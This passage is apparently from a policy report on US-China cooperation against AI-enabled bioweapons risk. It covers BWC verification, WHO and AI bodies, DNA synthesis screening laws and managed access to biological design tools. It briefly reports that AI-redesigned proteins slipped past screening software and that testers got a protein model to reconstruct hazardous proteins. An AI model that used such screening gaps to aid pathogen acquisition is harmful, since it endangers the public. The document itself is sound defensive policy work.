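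Even if the December talks fully succeed, they will not produce inspectors, because the draft would only have the 2027 Review Conference set up another working group to discuss verification. Some members insist that only legally binding measures can work, but the United States questioned that wording in August. In February, it had also proposed limiting the new group to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. The proposal would leave out Article IV, the part that matters most for misuse of AI by non-state actors.

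For AI, the most useful part of the package is a proposed scientific advisory mechanism. It would have a committee of up to 25 experts, report every year and convene temporary groups on particular subjects, normally at 60 days' notice. One such group could assess what open-weight models add to biological risk. But in February members still disagreed about whether their annual meeting could create these groups or whether only a Review Conference could. In August the chair set aside the wider question of the annual meeting's powers. Developers replace their models every few months, but if members had to wait for a Review Conference, a group proposed in 2028 could not start until 2032.

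Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to wonder whether to use the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations after an attack but would do little about a model release.

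Verification under the BWC would mainly check what governments do. Inspectors who visit declared laboratories would be unlikely to find a small group working from a downloaded model. Against that kind of attacker, uneven national laws are a bigger weakness than the lack of inspectors.

### The American promise of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, also saw an opportunity to modernise the treaty.

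The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an expert who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that the White House published no plan and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the talks that December. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, instead spoke at a lunchtime side event in Geneva. The event's official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic for discussion. DiNanno said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his examples were more modest. AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and detect attacks early. When he returned to verification in his last paragraph, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

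Little seems to have happened since. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions mention no American proposal for such a system, although much of the August bargaining took place behind closed doors. The White House also has few people to develop one. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked there at the end of Biden's term. By August 2026, a small group had replaced them, including a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time RAND employee.

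Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect, compare and interpret information. For example, software could compare a country's declarations with its scientists' publications and flag a laboratory the country had not declared. Members would still have to decide which data to use and how to respond to a warning. China would be unlikely to trust an American system to judge Chinese laboratories. An open-weight model would have an advantage because every member could run the same copy and check the result.

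### What the two governments accuse each other of

In its annual reports on other countries' compliance with arms control commitments, the US State Department stated in the early 2020s that it could not tell whether China had eliminated a past biological weapons programme. It also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. China denies that it ever had a biological weapons programme. The State Department bases its charge on missing information and on research with both peaceful and military uses, and does not claim that China has a stockpile.

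Chinese officials have focused on American-funded laboratories abroad. In March 2022 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, and called on it to explain their work and accept verification. Funding a laboratory is not evidence that its staff make weapons, and the US government says it helps partner countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks.

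These disputes continue. In his 2025 speech Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", an allusion to the theory that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. In October 2026 a Russian official told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed components of biological weapons with the Pentagon's help, according to *МИД РФ: в лабораториях Украины разрабатывают компоненты биооружия* (2026), a report by the Moscow city outlet M24. The accusation keeps American laboratories on the agenda of a forum where China has also raised them.

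The accusations make verification more necessary but harder to negotiate. Each government can claim the other has something to hide, and each has reason to fear that inspectors would look for evidence to support an existing charge. Whenever Washington calls for enforcement, China can also point out that the United States rejected the proposed verification protocol in 2001.

The two delegations have struggled to agree even on voluntary measures. In August the United States proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists. Experts at Tianjin University wrote the guidelines with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. An earlier draft asked members to "endorse" them, and China said it could not accept wording weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events gives no reason for the American objection,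 so it may reflect general rivalry more than any particular accusation.

Talks about non-state actors can mostly avoid these disputes, because the two governments can warn each other about a dangerous model without agreeing about their past programmes. An alert about a suspicious outbreak would be more delicate, since the recipient could take it as an accusation.

### The World Health Organization

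The World Health Organization (WHO) has thousands of staff, and almost every country belongs to it, including China, but the United States left in January 2026. The WHO deals with outbreaks whatever their cause, so it would be essential after a biological attack, but it has no mandate to decide which AI models companies may publish. Goldsmith warns that without American leadership and money, the WHO may be poorly prepared to monitor outbreaks of new or modified pathogens.

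The WHO is also slow to make new rules. Its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. They missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 negotiators asked for up to a year more, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Another round in July ended without consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, while poorer ones fear they would then share their data with no guarantee of receiving vaccines. Anonymous access would also make it harder to learn who was collecting pathogen data to train a model.

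### AI bodies, old and new

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both suit China, which wants the UN to lead on AI governance. Neither can make rules, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses. The panel could still publish a summary of the evidence on how much AI helps people make biological weapons, which neither the US nor China could easily dismiss as the other's propaganda.

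Washington opposes anything stronger. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official saw potential benefits in working with other countries on real-world harms. Those would include biological misuse, though the official was talking about working with allies.

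NAAIMES, the network of government testing institutes, has the most relevant skills but no authority over companies, and China is not a member. Its members could invite a Chinese institute to a single exercise without admitting China to the network. Both governments might find that easier to accept than membership.

Xiao writes that some in Washington see China's World AI Cooperation Organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, so the United States is very unlikely to join. The organisation's work could still cover biological AI risks, since the chair's statement at the Shanghai conference where it was launched called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. It could also bring safety testing to developing countries that use Chinese models, if Beijing wanted it to.

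Belfield's proposed inspection agency would share the benefits of AI as well as guard against its dangers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. He would have governments build it in stages. They would start with joint tests, expand the network of institutes, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance, and only then try out inspections of data centres.

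His best argument is that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods covered by nuclear supplier controls, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. An agency could therefore concentrate on five to ten big AI companies. This focus would still miss biological design tools and fine-tuned models, which need far fewer chips.

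The nuclear precedent was also slow. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that requires most countries to accept its inspections did not come into force until 1970.

The last column of the table is a judgement based on each government's record.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Staff and skills | Speed | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Both countries | Bans the weapons; no AI rules | A handful of permanent staff | Major decisions about every five years | The ban, yes; verification, no |
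| WHO | China only | Outbreaks | Thousands of staff, mostly in health | Quick in emergencies, slow on new rules | Not to Washington |
| UN AI panel and dialogue | Open to both | Assessment and discussion | 40 experts | Regular reports and meetings | For evidence, perhaps; for rules, not to Washington |
| NAAIMES | United States only | Testing methods | Specialists in national institutes | Months | For a single joint exercise, possibly |
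| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | AI cooperation and access | Too new to judge | Too new to judge | Not to Washington |
| New AI agency | Would need both | Could include inspection | None yet | Years or decades | Not at present |

### Which tasks need a treaty

Most of the useful work on governing biological AI risks does not need an international body. Only a government can fine its own developers or stop a release, so even a treaty would depend on national laws. The United States and China can start passing such laws in parallel before any treaty exists.

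| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about dangerous models | An arrangement between the two governments |
| Comparing tests and summarising evidence | Cooperation between institutes, the UN panel or a BWC expert group |
| Testing models before publication, reporting incidents and punishing violations | Parallel national laws |
| Entering another country's laboratories or AI companies to inspect them | A treaty |
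| A lasting worldwide ban on publishing certain models | A treaty, carried out through national laws |

A treaty is most useful when a country must give up something valuable for a long time. Without one, a new government could drop a publishing ban as soon as the country's developers complained, and third countries would have no duty to adopt the ban. Countries can also withdraw from treaties, but they usually have to give notice and state their reasons.

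The United States would first have to become more willing to accept binding rules. Its presidents need two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the current administration prefers voluntary commitments even for weapons. *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that at talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the administration proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. China would have to let outsiders check its laboratories or companies. It has been readier to demand such checks of the United States than to offer them. Both countries would also need a definition of dangerous capability that testers could apply reliably.

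Decision-making by consensus is another obstacle. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the autonomous weapons talks, as it had at the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025. Governments sometimes avoid this by negotiating outside the usual forum, as a coalition of countries did for the 1997 treaty against landmines, but the United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty. A treaty on open-weight models would achieve very little without the United States and China, the two main publishers.

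A better method is the one used to create the BWC, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text before asking other countries to join. The United States and China could do the same on a small scale in 2027 by jointly proposing that Article IV covers testing AI models for biological risks. Poorer countries would probably want something in return, such as access to the tests and to models that pass them. Russia and Iran, which have raised objections in recent sessions, might still block the proposal. In that case, the United States and China could put the same wording into their own laws and invite other countries to copy it.

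## International controls on DNA synthesis and biological design tools

Making a virus from its published genetic sequence requires physical DNA, which laboratories commonly buy from companies that make it to order. A government can require those companies to check what they sell and who is buying, and it can press developers to limit access to the riskiest biological design tools. Neither step requires a new treaty or a decision about which chatbots are too dangerous to publish.

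### Controls that work whichever model a person used

A check on DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a Chinese open-weight model, an American closed one or a textbook, so governments do not have to revise it every time a developer releases a stronger model. It also leaves nearly all open-weight releases unrestricted, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up a policy it values. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, with little on AI developers.

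Screening covers only one route to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Screening also does little to stop an insider who already works with dangerous samples.

Controls on design tools apply earlier, before anyone orders anything, and they complement screening because some AI-made designs may get past it.

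### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory that is developing a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus.

1. **Order.** The laboratory sends the supplier a text file containing the genetic sequence, with the name and address of the buyer.
2. **Sequence check.** Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It should also check the protein that the DNA would produce, since different stretches of DNA can code for the same protein. In this case it finds a match, which specialists call a "sequence of concern".
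3. **Customer check.** The supplier confirms that the buyer exists, works at the university and has a plausible reason for wanting the gene.
4. **Escalation.** A specialist reviews the order and may ask the laboratory for more information. The supplier then fills the order, delays it or refuses it, and reports it to the authorities if the doubts remain.
5. **Record.** The supplier keeps the order and the reasons for its decision, so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

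A match alone is weak evidence of misuse, because vaccine researchers need genes from dangerous viruses. Checking the customer is therefore as important as the screening software, and it usually takes more work.

The international standard for making synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, dates from 2024 and includes biosecurity requirements. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards. Alignment would also make the rules easier for Chinese suppliers to accept, since an international body wrote the standards.

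In 2009 a group of DNA synthesis suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a shared screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. ChinaTalk estimates that companies with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity now screen voluntarily.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the weakness of voluntary screening. His company screens its orders and customers, which costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips these checks may win the order. He and other suppliers want the government to regulate them, partly because a legal duty to screen would remove that advantage.

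### American rules since May 2025

The Biden administration's 2024 framework required researchers with federal life-science grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, and suppliers attested to their own compliance. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months.

According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), DNA suppliers were due to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions on 13 October 2026, even if those sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it by early October.

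The White House finally published a replacement on 5 November. Under the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier has to do:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units, or "letters", of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified;
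- verify its customers;
- report orders that raise unresolved concerns;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which is much better than letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to police their purchases.

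The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them can ignore it. NIST's work also depends on funding it may not get, and a later president could rewrite the policy.

Congress could close the gap by requiring all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Secretary to impose that requirement, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to act that session, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. By mid-November neither bill had passed, and NTI was aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

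### Chinese law and practice

ChinaTalk reported shortly before the new American policy that China had no mandatory national screening system either. Two of the largest suppliers with Chinese roots, BGI and GenScript, belong to the voluntary consortium. Chinese companies and experts have also worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that offers suppliers a baseline screening tool.

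Chinese law puts more of its duties on the people who buy and use biological materials. Under the Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk biotechnology research, and they must get official approval or file their plans. Anyone who buys equipment or biological agents on a control list must register the purchase so that officials can trace it, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026).

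These rules could make screening fairly easy to add. A supplier could ask for proof of the approval or filing that the customer already needs, and regulators could perhaps use the control list to cover DNA synthesisers. According to ChinaTalk, China may have an advantage in customer checks because it already verifies the identity of most of its population for other purposes. But these identity checks would help much less with foreign customers.

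### What screening misses

Some suppliers do not screen orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit legal duty to screen. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so Chan and colleagues recommend that suppliers share records to spot suspicious patterns together. Sharing records would be awkward between American and Chinese companies because orders reveal what customers are researching.

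Encryption can solve part of this problem. SecureDNA compares a DNA order with a list of dangerous sequences without showing the order to the list's owner or the list to the supplier. Cryptographers from the US and China helped design it, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, so no outside company sees the order. They still have technical limits, and ChinaTalk says that they are "not yet magic pathogen printers". The new American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with narrow exceptions for offline work. It does not cover machines already in use, but encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them.

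AI may also make the sequence check less reliable. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, and a design tool can change a protein's sequence while preserving its function. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that existing screening tools did not reliably detect the new versions. After the researchers alerted the people who could fix the problem, revised software caught far more of them. This suggests that screening software can be repaired, but companies will have to keep updating it as design tools improve.

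### Managed access to design tools and data

An NTI framework calls for managed access to biological AI models that contribute to biosecurity risks, meaning that developers would let only approved people use them. Most biological tools would stay open.

Chan and colleagues explain that controlling access matters more for these tools than for chatbots because a model trained on genomes or proteins cannot interpret a user's intentions or refuse a request. As with Evo 2, filtering the training data helps only partly. Testers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct hazardous proteins even though its developers had left such sequences out.

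Chan and colleagues describe a range of ways to release a tool, which differ in who is admitted and in what they receive:

| Type of release | Who is admitted | What they receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone | The whole model, permanently | Nobody, after publication |
| Vetted access | Researchers with a confirmed identity and purpose | The model, under agreed conditions | The developer, or a body it trusts |
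| Service only | Registered users | Results, but not the weights | The developer, which can also keep logs and end access |

Vetted access still depends on every approved researcher keeping the file safe, because one leaked copy would make the tool openly available. The few most dangerous tools would be more secure if researchers used them through a hosted service instead of receiving the file.

Sensitive data can be handled in a similar way. After the experiment with redesigned proteins, the researchers gave IBBIS their most sensitive data and methods. IBBIS reviews who is asking and why, and grants different levels of access. This lets biologists elsewhere check the work without the researchers publishing a guide to defeating DNA screening.

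Managed access cannot restrict data that is already public. Scientists have shared the genomes of dangerous viruses for decades, and vaccine developers rely on them. Managed access makes more sense for new data that would teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous, such as large sets of measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour.

### The objection from open science

Many biologists would object that science advances because anyone can check, repeat and extend published work. A committee deciding who may use a tool will probably trust a professor at Stanford more than a doctoral student in Nairobi, although the student may be closer to the next outbreak. Vetting also takes time, which matters in an epidemic.

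The best way to avoid delaying legitimate research is to keep the restricted category small. A tool that predicts the shape of ordinary proteins should stay open, but one specialised in making human viruses spread more easily could require approval, since few users would need it within a week. An institution could vouch for a student, and developers could approve public health laboratories before an emergency. Medical researchers have worked this way for years with human genetic data, which they often receive only after a committee reviews their plans.

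That precedent also shows how access can come to depend on nationality. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled databases, regardless of the individual researcher's merits. China revised its own rules on human genetic material in November 2026. Foreign organisations may not collect it in China and need a Chinese partner to use it in research, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*.

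Both governments have reasons for these rules, including privacy and national security. But if American gatekeepers shut out every Chinese virologist, Chinese laboratories would have more reason to build and publish equivalent tools. A managed-access agreement between the two countries would have to guarantee that qualified scientists from both could at least apply.

### The February 2026 joint statement

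The most detailed unofficial agreement on these subjects came out of a Track II meeting on biosecurity in Beijing in November 2025, attended by American and Chinese experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. Jaime Yassif, then a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), co-chaired the meeting and signed the agreement three months later. NTI is an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. CACDA is formally non-governmental but has close ties to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

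NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) calls on the international community to do seven things:

- treat the misuse of biology by non-state actors as a shared priority;
- assess new biological risks together, including those that involve AI;
- invest in technical safeguards for AI in biology;
- pursue "mandatory nucleic acid synthesis and customer screening requirements";
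- help experts to write joint standards for overseeing research that could be misused;
- develop rules against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, which the immune system might fail to recognise;
- train younger biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The fourth item is the most useful to an adviser because it names a specific legal duty that experts from both countries support. The signatories added that the requirements should fit each country's laws and practices, so China could write a rule quite different from the American one. The statement does not mention open-weight models, and its call for technical safeguards is too general for a developer to act on before a release.

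Neither government has formally adopted the statement. The November US policy fulfills part of the fourth item, but it implements an executive order that Trump signed six months before the Beijing meeting, so the statement probably did not cause it. China has not announced an equivalent policy. NTI and CACDA plan to continue the dialogue.

### Scientists' statements and the Tianjin guidelines

Senior AI researchers have an unofficial channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in London in April 2026. At its March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants including Andrew Yao and Canada's Yoshua Bengio set a red line on weapons, agreeing that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. A developer could apply that red line to an open-weight model before publishing it, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has made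 it a legal condition of release.

Under the ten principles of the 2021 Tianjin guidelines, biologists and their institutions should obey the law, weigh the possible harm from their research, manage risks throughout a project, take care in publishing results and train students in biosecurity. Scientific bodies such as the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, have endorsed the guidelines, but countries do not sign them as they would a treaty.

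The American objection to mentioning the guidelines at the BWC is a poor sign for cooperation. But the guidelines would add little protection against terrorists, who do not follow codes of conduct. They are more likely to prevent careless work by honest scientists.

### How feasible each measure is

The last column of the table is a judgement about the next two years.

| Measure | Cost | Coverage needed | If one large country stays out | Chance that both adopt it |
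|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | Low for each order; highest for small suppliers | Nearly all suppliers | Buyers know where to find unscreened DNA | Fair, through separate laws |
| Checks built into new benchtop machines | Low to moderate | All major manufacturers | Buyers can import unprotected machines | Fair, but slower in China |
| Warnings about suspicious customers | Low | Useful with only two countries | No benefit | Possible, through the AI incident channel |
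| Managed access to the riskiest design tools | Moderate for researchers | Every developer of an equivalent tool | Delay at best | Low as law, better as a voluntary practice |
| Managed access to sensitive new data | Moderate | The main databases and laboratories | Partial protection | Likely separately, unlikely jointly |
| A code of conduct for scientists | Very low | Any | Little change | Possible, with little effect on misuse |

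Screening costs little compared with an epidemic. ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening prevents £3.50 in losses, but that figure depends heavily on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody knows. Large suppliers already pay for screening voluntarily, which is more persuasive evidence that it is worth the cost.

The level of coverage needed is harder to judge. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists a funder's targets for 2030, which include more than 80% of companies screening and 90% of providers catching dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

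If 72% of suppliers refuse a bad order but none report it, a buyer who tries three at random has a 63% chance of finding one that will fill it (1 − 0.72³). If the suppliers that refuse also report the buyer, the first attempt has a 72% chance of alerting the police. Reporting therefore matters nearly as much as detection. Warnings also have to cross borders, because a buyer turned away by a supplier in Shanghai could try one in California the next day.

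These figures assume that buyers cannot tell which suppliers are careless, so the funder's plan includes keeping buyers uncertain about this. That uncertainty largely disappears when a whole country has no screening law. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, so exempting it would leave a large and obvious gap, although the biggest Chinese suppliers would presumably keep screening.

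Other countries could respond by controlling imports. In May 2026, more than 120 Australian experts, parliamentarians and members of the public asked their government to block synthetic DNA from suppliers that do not screen orders, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026). Customs officers would struggle to find small tubes of DNA in the post, but law-abiding laboratories would comply, and suppliers that do not screen would lose them as customers.

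Access to the American market could have a similar effect. Hopkins expects that suppliers around the world would screen to keep American customers, which might spread the practice faster than diplomacy. But Chinese suppliers would have little commercial reason to meet American screening rules if they expected to lose their American customers anyway. By 18 December the White House budget office is due to name "biotechnology companies of concern" under the BIOSECURE Act, and the Treasury has proposed barring certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

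Screening still has a better chance than most AI measures because neither country has to wait for the other. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated cooperation", in which each side visibly does something it wants to do anyway. Compliance is also fairly easy to check. Each government could let the other's experts send its domestic suppliers harmless test orders designed to trigger the screening software. The suppliers would not know which orders were tests, and the experts would not need to enter a laboratory.

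China could plausibly pass a DNA synthesis screening law within two years, since it already has the legal basis and its industry has no strong reason to resist. Beijing would find it easier to present the law as its own public health measure than as a concession to Washington. In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether Congress will extend the White House's current requirements for federal grantees to private buyers.
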